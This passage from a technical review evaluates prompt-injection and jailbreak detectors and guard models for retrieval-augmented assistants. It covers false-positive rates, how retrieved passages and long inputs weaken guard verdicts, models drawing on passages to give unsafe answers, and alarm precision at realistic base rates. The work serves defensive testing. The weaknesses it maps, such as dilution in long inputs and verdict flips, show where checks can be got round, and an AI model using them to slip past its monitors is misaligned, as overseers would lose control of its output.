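Liu tested tool outputs, which are mostly short records with field names and values. Retrieved passages are more often several paragraphs of prose, and ProtectAI's results show that false-positive rates can differ greatly between the two. *PIShield* (2025) also reports extremely high false-positive rates for several detectors on long harmless documents. Liu's comparison is good evidence that benchmark rankings are unreliable, but it does not identify the best detector for a document store.

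The recall figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test. A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing real traffic, so the false-positive rate may be higher than 1%.

The AgentDojo figures are based on fewer distinct outputs than the totals suggest. Liu calculated recall using three attack templates, which gave 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. An output counts as harmless only if it matches the one from the clean run. Since 585 is three times 195, the harmless set apparently contains the same 195 outputs three times. At a false-positive limit of 1%, a detector can flag only one or two distinct harmless outputs, so a single one with an unusually high score can change its recall a lot. For one of the judges, the published recall is 55.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's weak result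 is more reliable, because its false-positive rate of 20% at the usual threshold corresponds to about 39 of the 195 outputs.

All the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, and attackers who adapt their wording to a particular detector would lower these recall figures.

### Injections from real web pages

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, used injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser. Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair share a topic and layout, but only one contains an injection, so a detector cannot score well just by recognising where a page came from. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection was found on a live page between September 2025 and September 2026. A language model rewrote the rest of each page to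 protect privacy.

Even the newest general models raised many false alarms on clean pages. With the pages in HTML, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 25.3% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 66.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0%, but its published accuracy implies that it found about 80% of the injections, compared with about 97% for GPT-6 Astra. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on pages from the same benchmark flagged 1.4% of clean pages and found about 98% of the injections. When they converted the same pages to Markdown, a plainer text format that many retrieval systems use, the share of clean pages it flagged rose to 7.4%.

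The recall figures are probably too high for all these models. A page entered the benchmark only after a classifier or a pattern search had flagged it and three language models had mostly agreed that it contained an injection. The test therefore likely excludes injections that language models tend to miss. The researchers' own detector has a further advantage, because its training pages were selected and rewritten in the same way as the test pages.

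### Harmless text about security

Among harmless texts, those about security are often the hardest for these detectors to classify correctly. For each detector that Shire and Kim ran on their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, the table gives the F1 score in the main test and the share of the 1,472 harmless security prompts that the detector flagged.

| Detector | F1 in the main test | Harmless security prompts flagged |
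|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 18% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 22% |
| DeBERTa, trained for the benchmark | 0.988 | 38% |
| Word-frequency model, trained for the benchmark | 0.966 | 41% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the benchmark | 0.983 | 47% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% |

The detectors other than DeBERTa-PI had false-positive rates of 15% to 47%. The two general safety models flagged the fewest harmless prompts but missed more than half of the attacks. The three models trained on the benchmark's own attacks had the highest F1 scores and flagged 38% to 47% of the harmless prompts.

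Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times each with different random starting values. They then looked for a threshold that would keep F1 at 0.95 or above in the main test and flag at most 10% of the 872 harmless security prompts from public collections. No run had such a threshold. Among thresholds that met the F1 condition, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 23% for DeBERTa and 28% for DistilBERT.

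The cause is that DeBERTa gave very high scores to about a third of the harmless security prompts, so a threshold above those scores would also let many real attacks through. Rescaling the scores did not help either. Shire and Kim used a standard method that roughly halved the error in the models' confidence scores, but it didn't change the order of the texts or the number flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

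The conclusion depends partly on how much recall a developer wants to keep. DistilBERT could meet the 10% limit on the whole set of harmless security prompts, and even a 5% limit, if its recall fell to 79%. But Shire and Kim used the test labels to find the threshold for this result, and a developer would not have those labels. The best threshold also varied widely between training runs. For DeBERTa, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 with almost no difference in F1, so a developer who retrains a model cannot simply keep the old threshold.

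The wording and format of a harmless text also affect its score. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that asked the assistant to play a role, imagine a situation or run something, and 25% of the others. When Shire and Kim put some of the harmless security prompts into a data format used for tool outputs, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them. It flagged 80% when they surrounded the prompts with other text to resemble a retrieved passage.

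Some ordinary subjects can cause similar errors. The word-frequency model flagged about a quarter of 250 harmless texts from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, but none of 250 medical texts. A law firm and a hospital could therefore get very different results from the same detector.

### Harmless retrieved passages

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a three-layer defence for retrieved passages, using 847 attacks and 500 harmless passages with seven language models. First, a filter compared each passage's embedding with those of known attacks and harmless passages, and looked for suspicious words. The application then marked the passages as reference material in the model's input, and a final check examined the answer.

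The filter alone flagged 8.2% of the harmless passages, while all three layers together flagged 5.7%. Most of the flagged passages contained language that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation for system commands. Without a defence, 73.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.7% with all three layers.

Adding layers reduced false alarms. Ramakrishnan and Balaji explain that the final check looks at what the model did with a passage, so it can clear one that only looked suspicious. That is plausible, but the paper does not explain why the false-alarm rate had already fallen to 6.4% after the second layer, which only changes the model's input and should not affect what the filter flags.

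The 5.7% is one of the few published rates for harmless retrieved passages, and it gives a rough idea of the rate that might apply to a store of technical manuals. It is a weak basis for predicting the rate in a current application, because the models tested included GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence. The researchers also report that the models kept 94.3% of their normal performance, but they measured this partly on general knowledge and reasoning tests that don't require retrieved documents, so removing a needed passage would not lower the scores on those tests.

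### Jailbreaks in users' messages

Thresholds for jailbreak detectors also depend on the harmless text used to set them. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a model's internal values, such as its activations, on four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of the instructions in Dolly, a curated collection, and then ran it on harmless messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these messages, depending on the chat model.

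MTK's harmless reference prompts included some from Dolly, so other Dolly prompts got unusually low scores, and the threshold set on them was too low for real messages. The small sample of 200 Dolly prompts was not the main cause of the false positives, since setting the threshold on equally small samples of real messages gave a lower false-positive rate.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using real messages, the false-positive rate was close to 5%, but many more attacks got through. With Llama 2, average recall across the twelve attack families fell from 97% to 57%. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the best combination of detector and chat model had an average recall of only 41.6%, despite an AUC of 0.938.

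Detection rates vary widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. Recall rose this sharply because the attacks in that family got nearly identical scores, so a small change in the threshold affected most of them at once. A single recall figure for such a family is of little use unless the developer also knows the recall at nearby thresholds.

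The researchers also added examples of a missed attack family to MTK's reference prompts. With Llama 3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same change made the detector worse at catching the added family, and average recall for the others fell from 47% to 10%. Developers therefore have to rerun the whole test after a fix for one attack. Both are older chat models, and the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

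*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports much lower false-positive rates on one set of harmless prompts: 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for a version of Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. PIDS-Bench used different harmless prompts, so its 15% rate for Prompt Guard 2 is consistent with these figures. Neither test predicts the rate for a particular application unless its users write messages similar to the test prompts.

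### Testing a detector for a particular application

For a company that wants to screen the passages its assistant retrieves from personnel handbooks and IT manuals, the most useful first step is to run several detectors on passages that real questions have retrieved, formatted and split as they are in the application. A person then checks whether the flagged passages are harmless. This test needs no attacks, and it would quickly rule out a detector that flags every page with commands for restarting a server. Liu's results suggest that a detector with many false alarms on one set of records will probably have many on similar ones.

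Measuring a detector's false-positive rate may take more harmless passages than the company expects. If the true rate is 1%, the probability that the detector flags none of 300 independent passages is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even a test with no false positives in 300 passages only just rules out a rate of 1%. With 3,000 passages, a detector with that rate would typically flag between 19 and 41. Passages from one manual tend to resemble each other, so the sample should cover many documents.

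The company should set the threshold on some documents and measure the false-positive rate on others. If passages from the same manual are in both groups, the threshold will suit that manual and the measured rate will be too low.

To measure recall, the company can plant test instructions in copies of harmless passages, so that each attack has a clean version for comparison, as in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. If the attacks came from a public collection and the harmless passages from the company's own handbooks, a detector could score well just by telling the two sources apart. The company should write new instructions, because a detector's makers may have trained it on public ones.

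The test instructions should target the harms possible in this application, and the company should count the results for each type of harm separately, because a detector that catches 90% of all the test instructions may still miss every one that changes an answer. If the assistant only answers questions, the main risks are a false answer and the disclosure of private data. If it can also restart servers or send emails, the test needs instructions for those actions too.

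The company should test the check on users' questions separately, with real messages if it is allowed to use them. These should include some from the IT security team, whose ordinary questions are among the most likely to cause false alarms. For jailbreaks, the company should measure recall for each kind of attack at the chosen threshold and at slightly higher and lower ones.

The test on harmless text takes little effort, so the company can repeat it whenever it changes the detector, adds a new kind of document or converts its files to another format. Liu found that removing tables, badges and links from software documentation cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%, so changing how the application extracts text can matter as much as changing the detector.

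## What retrieved documents do to answers and to the checks

Retrieved passages can change what the application's model will write and a guard model's verdict on a question or an answer. Both effects occur with ordinary, untampered passages. Safety tests on short questions without passages may therefore overstate how well the model and the guard perform.

### Unsafe answers with and without passages

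An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, which it had to use as its only source. They assumed that an application should answer none of the questions, and used Llama Guard 2 to classify which answers were unsafe. The paper gives separate rates for safe and unsafe paragraphs. The overall rates given below for answers with retrieved paragraphs are calculated from those figures.

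| Model | No passages | With passages | All five passages safe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
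| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when given retrieved passages. Without passages, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 harm categories, mainly legal advice, malware and financial advice. This rose to all 16 when passages were added.

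Gemma was probably safer with passages partly because it was bad at using them, so its apparent improvement is misleading. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. The other models answered at least 63% correctly and refused fewer than 5%.

The experiment used only one guard model to judge the answers, and all eleven models it tested are now old. The instructions to the models changed along with the passages, so part of the increase may come from the new wording. Letting the models also use their own knowledge made almost no difference, so restricting them to the passages is unlikely to be the cause.

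### Why safe passages can lead to unsafe answers

Unsafe passages explain only a small part of the increase in unsafe answers. The researchers counted a passage as unsafe if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B classified it that way, and 5.3% of the sets of five retrieved passages contained at least one. Most of these were about malware. For Llama 3 8B, 82% of the unsafe answers came with five safe passages. A filter that replaced every unsafe passage with a safe one would have lowered the model's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

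An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers given when the retrieved passages were safe, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage about why people deny climate change and how to respond to deniers into a speech promoting denial. In other answers, it added dangerous information from its own knowledge, although it had been instructed not to.

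The researchers suspect that safety training is the reason. It teaches a model to refuse harmful questions, but a request to answer from documents looks more like an ordinary summarising task, which the model then completes as helpfully as it can. This would explain why even one passage noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and why more passages tended to make it worse. The study did not test this explanation directly.

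Models that were safer without retrieved passages were mostly also safer with them, so a developer can still use ordinary safety tests to choose between models. Jailbreak tests transfer less well, and a jailbreak's failure in one setting is weak evidence about the other. Prompts that got past a model without passages often failed once retrieval was on, and prompts tuned to one set of passages could cause the system to retrieve different ones.

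### Passages with and without the harmful answer

A real search returns passages of varying quality, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of a dangerous passage from that of a related but harmless one. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the passages themselves. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions, each with its answer in a particular Wikipedia article, and tested five newer open models on 346 of them. Each model was given the questions with no passages, with passages that included the answer, with passages on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless passages.

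The table shows the share of harmful questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model | No passages | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

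Three guard models also voted on whether each answer was unsafe. They judged fewer answers unsafe than the number that were correct, partly because they passed some that they probably should have flagged, such as descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes. Every answering model gave its highest share of unsafe answers when a passage contained the answer. These passages came from Wikipedia, which many developers would regard as a safe source, and no attacker had planted them.

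Passages on the same topic had a much weaker effect than An and colleagues found. Compared with answers given without passages, the share of unsafe answers stayed about the same or fell for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi and rose clearly for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a question without passages, but when passages were added, its answer included a list of dangerous steps after a note that the documents lacked the requested information.

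The difference may come from the questions, because a detail from one article is hard to supply without that article, while a model can answer a more general harmful question from its own knowledge. The results also depend on which model judges the answers. Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed fairly well (kappa 0.66), but neither had a kappa above 0.5 with ShieldGemma. On fraud, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers and WildGuard flagged 16.2%.

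Random passages led to the fewest unsafe answers, which suggests that a longer input alone is not enough to make a model unsafe. But many of the refusals had little to do with safety. When Phi-4 was given a question about causing fatal car accidents and no passages, it refused because the request was harmful. When the same question came with passages about gardening, it replied that the documents did not cover the subject, and that kind of refusal offers no protection once the search finds a document that does.

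Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran each test only once and left out commercial models, whose terms of use forbid such questions. Still, the two studies give developers good reason to test the model with passages from their own document store, including the most dangerous ones that belong there. For example, a chemical company's safety manuals may explain which substances react violently.

### When passages change a guard's verdict

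An answer check could catch many of these unsafe answers, but passages can change its verdict too. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, had guards judge the same case with and without retrieved passages and counted how often the verdict changed. (An earlier version of the paper had "Unsafe" in place of "Brittle".) The flip rate is

flip rate = cases with two different verdicts / all cases.

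If a guard judges 1,000 questions and changes its verdict on 110 of them when the retrieved passages are added, its flip rate is 11%. The test takes little work because nobody has to label the questions first. But a flip does not show which verdict was right, and a low flip rate does not prove that a guard is accurate, since a guard that passes everything has a flip rate of zero.

The study used 6,795 harmful questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and about 54,000 answers from eight language models. It tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are general models prompted to act as guards. On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the guards' verdicts on questions and 8.4% of their verdicts on answers.

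All the questions were harmful, so the correct verdict was always "unsafe", and 72% of the changes in verdict were from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, it missed about 22 that it had previously caught and caught about 2 that it had previously missed.

The answers had no labels, so the researchers judged 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guard. In 64% of them, the guard had gone from right to wrong. This share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, though the small samples make the figures for individual guards rough estimates. The researchers conclude that passages often make guards miss harmful answers. However, when they added 50 flips from harmless questions, 46.5% of the 200 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", meaning that the guard flagged an answer it had previously passed.

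### Which part of the context matters

Adding just one passage caused most of the flips. With gpt-oss-20b as the answer check, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For some question checks, adding more passages also meant that a larger share of flips went in the wrong direction. For Llama Guard 4, that share rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

The relevance of the passages had a modest effect. Random passages lowered the flip rate for four of the five answer checks, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the results for questions were mixed. Searching by embeddings instead of matching words lowered most of the flip rates but did not eliminate flips. Flip rates also varied with the model that wrote the answer. Answers from Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips for Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most for gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers could not explain why.

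The pattern was clearest when She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions, many of which looked dangerous. Adding passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Like a higher threshold for flagging questions, calm encyclopaedia text apparently makes a question check more likely to return "safe", which reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful questions through.

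Two remedies helped only a little. More reasoning before the verdict lowered the flip rate of gpt-oss-120b by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. The smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of space for its reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. An instruction to ignore the passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five question checks and all five answer checks, but for four of the question checks a larger share of the remaining flips went in the wrong direction. Even with the instruction, the passages remain in the input and can still influence the verdict.

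For a question check, the developer can avoid the problem by giving the guard only the user's question, before the application adds passages. An answer check for toxic or dangerous content can often work with just the question and the answer. A check for leaked personal data may also need the passages, and the developer should measure its flip rate and label a sample of the flips.

### Harmful text in a long input

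In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how well guards find a short harmful text in a much longer harmless one. They took labelled questions and answers from 17 public test sets, surrounded them with Wikipedia text, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested fifteen guards, counting two Qwen3Guard models twice because each has a strict and a lenient setting.

Average recall fell from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest. The table gives the figures for six of the guards.

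| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

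At about 1,000 words, the length of five 200-word retrieved passages, gpt-oss-safeguard had lost almost none of its ability to detect harmful texts, but Llama Guard 3 already missed more than six in ten. The share of harmless texts that the guards passed hardly changed with length, so a developer who watched only for false alarms would not notice the problem. WildGuard was an exception. At the longest length, about 40% of its outputs had no readable verdict, and the test counted these as errors.

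Chen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to dilution. To classify an input, a guard model gives each token a weight (its attention), and the weights add up to 1, so adding harmless text leaves less attention for the harmful text. In the six guards they examined, the share of attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, until "safe" often scored higher.

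Two further tests support this. When the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, recall fell by only 18 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points when the rest of the input was harmless. The repetition gave each guard many chances to notice the text, so the comparison probably understates the effect of length itself. In a more direct test on long inputs, the recall of six guards rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when the researchers hid the harmless text from them. When the researchers kept an equal amount of harmless text instead of the harmful part, recall fell to 24.0%.

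Guards also found harmful text more easily near the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, which is a problem for applications that join several passages into one input. But recall was a few points higher when the surrounding text was on the same topic, as it usually is in retrieved passages. The losses were smaller, but still large, when real chatbot conversations, program code or Chinese text replaced the English Wikipedia text.

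### Checking long text in pieces

A simple way to counter dilution is to split the text into pieces, check each one separately and flag the whole text if the guard flags any piece. A harmful sentence makes up a much larger share of a piece than of the whole text. With pieces of 128 words, an input of 2,000 words needs 16 checks.

Chen and colleagues split inputs into pieces, choosing the size for each guard by the input's length and by whether it was a question or an answer. If a guard had already flagged an input before it was split, they kept that verdict. On their own test, the average F1 of six guards rose from 0.65 to 0.82. On a set of long jailbreaks full of harmful examples, average recall rose from 74% to 100%. Splitting brought little or no gain for the guards that had performed best on long inputs, and it did not help with inputs of only 256 words.

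Along with the extra detections, the false-positive rate on harmless texts rose from 16.9% to 29.4%, because each added piece is another chance of a false alarm. F1 hardly reflects this increase because more than half of the test texts were harmful. Splitting a text can also separate a quotation from its introduction, as in the tribunal example.

Another remedy strengthens the attention of a few components of the guard model that are good at picking out harmful text. It needs little extra computation, but it raised F1 only to 0.76, and the developer must have access to the model's internals. Many retrieval systems already store documents in short chunks, so the easiest option is often to check each chunk separately before the application joins them.

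### False alarms on long documents

Long documents can also make a detector flag too much. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injection detectors on research papers, CVs, email threads and code changes. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 documents of each kind and added an injected instruction to a copy of each. The table compares two generations of Meta's Prompt Guard.

| Documents | Prompt Guard 2: clean ones flagged | Prompt Guard 2: injections missed | First Prompt Guard: clean ones flagged | First Prompt Guard: injections missed |
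|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 75% | 0% | 4% | 62% |
| CVs | 41% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Email threads | 95% | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Code changes | 73% | 5% | 0% | 37% |

Because the sample was only 100 papers, the true rate for Prompt Guard 2 could be between about 66% and 82%. Artificial writing is not the main cause of the flags, because the detector also flagged 68% of 100 real conference papers. But in a different Liu's comparison of detectors on short tool outputs, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless texts.

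Length can explain some of this difference. A paper of 10,000 tokens has about twenty segments. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of segments, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.994²⁰, or about 11%, of clean papers. To reach 75%, it would have to flag almost 7% of segments. So the kind of text probably matters too, since papers and emails are connected prose that often addresses a reader.

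A detector from ProtectAI shows the opposite pattern. It flagged many harmless tool outputs in the earlier comparison, but on LongPIBench it flagged none of the clean documents and missed every injection. A company that screens whole reports therefore can't rely on error rates measured on database entries.

Liu and colleagues also tried different segment sizes. Smaller segments generally led to fewer missed injections but more false alarms, and no size gave any detector a good balance between the two.

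## What the error rates mean in deployment

Testers separately measure recall on attacks and the false-positive rate on harmless texts. A deployed application receives attacks and harmless texts mixed together, and almost all of its traffic is harmless. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful.

### From error rates to alarms

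Let π be the base rate, *R* the recall and *a* the false-positive rate. Of *N* texts, π*N* are bad and the detector flags *R*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless and it flags *a*(1 − π)*N* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*a*).

Take an assistant that receives 100,000 questions a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector with a recall of 70%.

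| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless questions flagged | Precision | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 999 | 6.5% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |

The second row would be much better, but a developer can seldom achieve it by raising the threshold. Some attacks score no higher than the harmless texts that cause false alarms, so a threshold that excludes those texts also excludes those attacks. PIGuard's recall collapsed in this way at the 1% limit in Liu's test. If recall in the example fell to 40%, the detector would raise 40 true and 100 false alarms. Precision would still rise from 6.5% to 29%, but missed attacks would double to 60.

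The same formula can be written as a ratio:

true alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × *R*/*a*.

The ratio of attacks to harmless questions depends on the traffic, and the ratio of recall to false-positive rate depends on the detector and its threshold. At a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the second ratio is 70, but there are 999 harmless questions for every attack, so the detector raises about 14 false alarms for each true one. The false-positive rate would have to be 0.07% for half of all alarms to be true at this base rate and recall.

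A good AUC does not guarantee usable precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and a threshold chosen for 80% recall. If 2% of cases were attacks, the detector would raise 12.2 false alarms for each attack it caught. If 0.1% were attacks, it would raise about 250, a precision of 0.4%. A second detector had an AUC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at the 2% base rate. Its threshold was also chosen for 80% recall, but its recall in the test was only 68%.

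The kind of harmless traffic mattered as much as the base rate in that study, because several detectors flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks. If a company trains its staff in security one week, the training may produce more of these cases and lower precision, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Few companies know their base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against impersonation and similar fraud, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible rates. In its example, a defence with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, and 8.3% if it is one in 1,000. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. For example, an assistant could run its strictest check only on requests to send a document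 outside the company. This would avoid many false alarms, but only the weaker checks would screen for attacks with other aims.

### Several checks for every question

A retrieval-augmented application usually checks several passages for each question. If a harmless passage passes with probability 1 − *a*, and the errors are independent, then *k* harmless passages all pass with probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

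1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm across five harmless passages is 4.9%. For a harmless document of 8,192 words, split into 64 pieces of 128 words, the probability is 47%. To keep that probability at 1%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of 0.2% per passage for five passages and 0.016% per piece for 64 pieces.

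False positives also add up across categories. Hsu and Berlin limited them to 0.1% per category, so their twelve-category detector could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

The checks' errors may not be independent, but the share of questions that trigger at least one false alarm always lies between *a* and *k* × *a*. It equals *a* if all the checks err on the same questions, and *k* × *a* if no two false alarms fall on the same question. For five passages, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the limits are 1% and 5%.

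Liu's data provide one test of the formula. The 339 harmless outputs came from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The third column below applies the formula with *k* = 3.5.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
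| First Prompt Guard | 31.9% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.5% | 28.9% |

The formula is nearly right for ProtectAI but predicts far too many blocked tasks for PIGuard and the first Prompt Guard. Some of the gap comes from using an average task length, because tasks differ in their number of outputs and a long task with four false alarms counts as only one blocked task.

However, all the detectors checked the same tasks, so length alone cannot explain why ProtectAI blocked 69% of them and PIGuard 60%, when their false alarm rates per output were almost the same. PIGuard's false alarms must be more concentrated, with several in some tasks and none in others. That would happen if a detector reacted to a format that all the outputs in a task share. The figures are rough because there were only 97 tasks. The 95% interval for PIGuard runs from 51% to 70%, and the prediction is just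 above that range.

When a detector's errors are concentrated in a few passages of a document store, fewer questions fail, but the same ones fail every time. If the detector wrongly flags a page of the server manual, every employee who needs that page gets an incomplete answer. A developer should therefore count the questions that lose a passage, and look at which ones they are, instead of calculating the number from the error rate per passage.

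### What a second detector adds

Repeated checks also give the application more chances to catch an attack. If two detectors each have a recall of 70% and make independent errors, both miss an attack with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. An application that blocks whatever either one flags would miss 9 of the 100 daily attacks instead of 30, but its false alarms would rise from 999 to 1,988.

Detectors often miss the same attacks, especially if they were trained on similar data. The value of adding a second detector therefore depends on its recall on the attacks that the first one missed, and its overall recall is a poor guide to this.

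*GuardrailAgent* tests a system of the same name that compares each question with known jailbreaks and descriptions of jailbreak methods. If the question passes, the system compares the model's answer with stored answers from successful jailbreaks. In jailbreak attempts on ChatGLM3-6B, an older chat model, the question check alone caught 93.1% and both checks together caught 93.9%.

Many attempts in that test never produced an unsafe answer, so the answer check had nothing to find. The researchers therefore ran a second test with only those jailbreaks that had made the unprotected model answer unsafely:

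| System | Missed by the question check | Share of these caught by the answer check | Caught by either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Llama Guard's question check caught 59.2% of these jailbreaks, and adding its answer check raised the total to 65%. If the answer check had been equally good and its errors independent, the two together would have caught 83%. One might expect more independence than this, because the answer is a different text from the question. The table does not show whether the answer checks were weak in general or only on the jailbreaks that the question checks missed. AutoDefense, which checks only answers, caught 47.3% of the whole set, but that set includes the easier cases.

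GuardrailAgent also adds to its collection every jailbreak that the question check missed and the answer check caught. In one experiment that started with an empty collection, the question check's recall rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. However, the answer check also missed about five in six of the successful jailbreaks that got past the question check, and the system cannot learn from attacks that both checks miss.

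Added layers helped much more in the three-layer defence by Ramakrishnan and Balaji. With the passage filter alone, 41.0% of attacks succeeded, and marking the passages cut this to 23.4%. The answer check then stopped 63% of the attacks that got through the first two layers. These layers work in quite different ways, which may make their errors less alike. However, the test used only older models and fixed attacks.

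An application can also block a text only when both detectors flag it. If their errors were independent, the two detectors in the example would both flag 49 attacks and only 10 harmless questions, a precision of 83%, but 51 attacks would pass. A cascade in which the second detector checks only the texts flagged by the first has the same effect. The number of harmless questions blocked would probably be higher than 10, because a harmless question about prompt injection is likely to mislead both detectors.

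Adding detectors can make the alarms less useful. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that recognises AI-generated images, a combination of detectors had 9.4 times the false-positive rate of one of its components. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the combination would have a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for that component alone.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

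Whether 14 false alarms for each attack are too many depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, *C*_FP the cost of acting against a harmless text, and *C*_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*C*_FP on average, and not acting costs *p* × *C*_FN. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *C*_FN is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, which rearranges to

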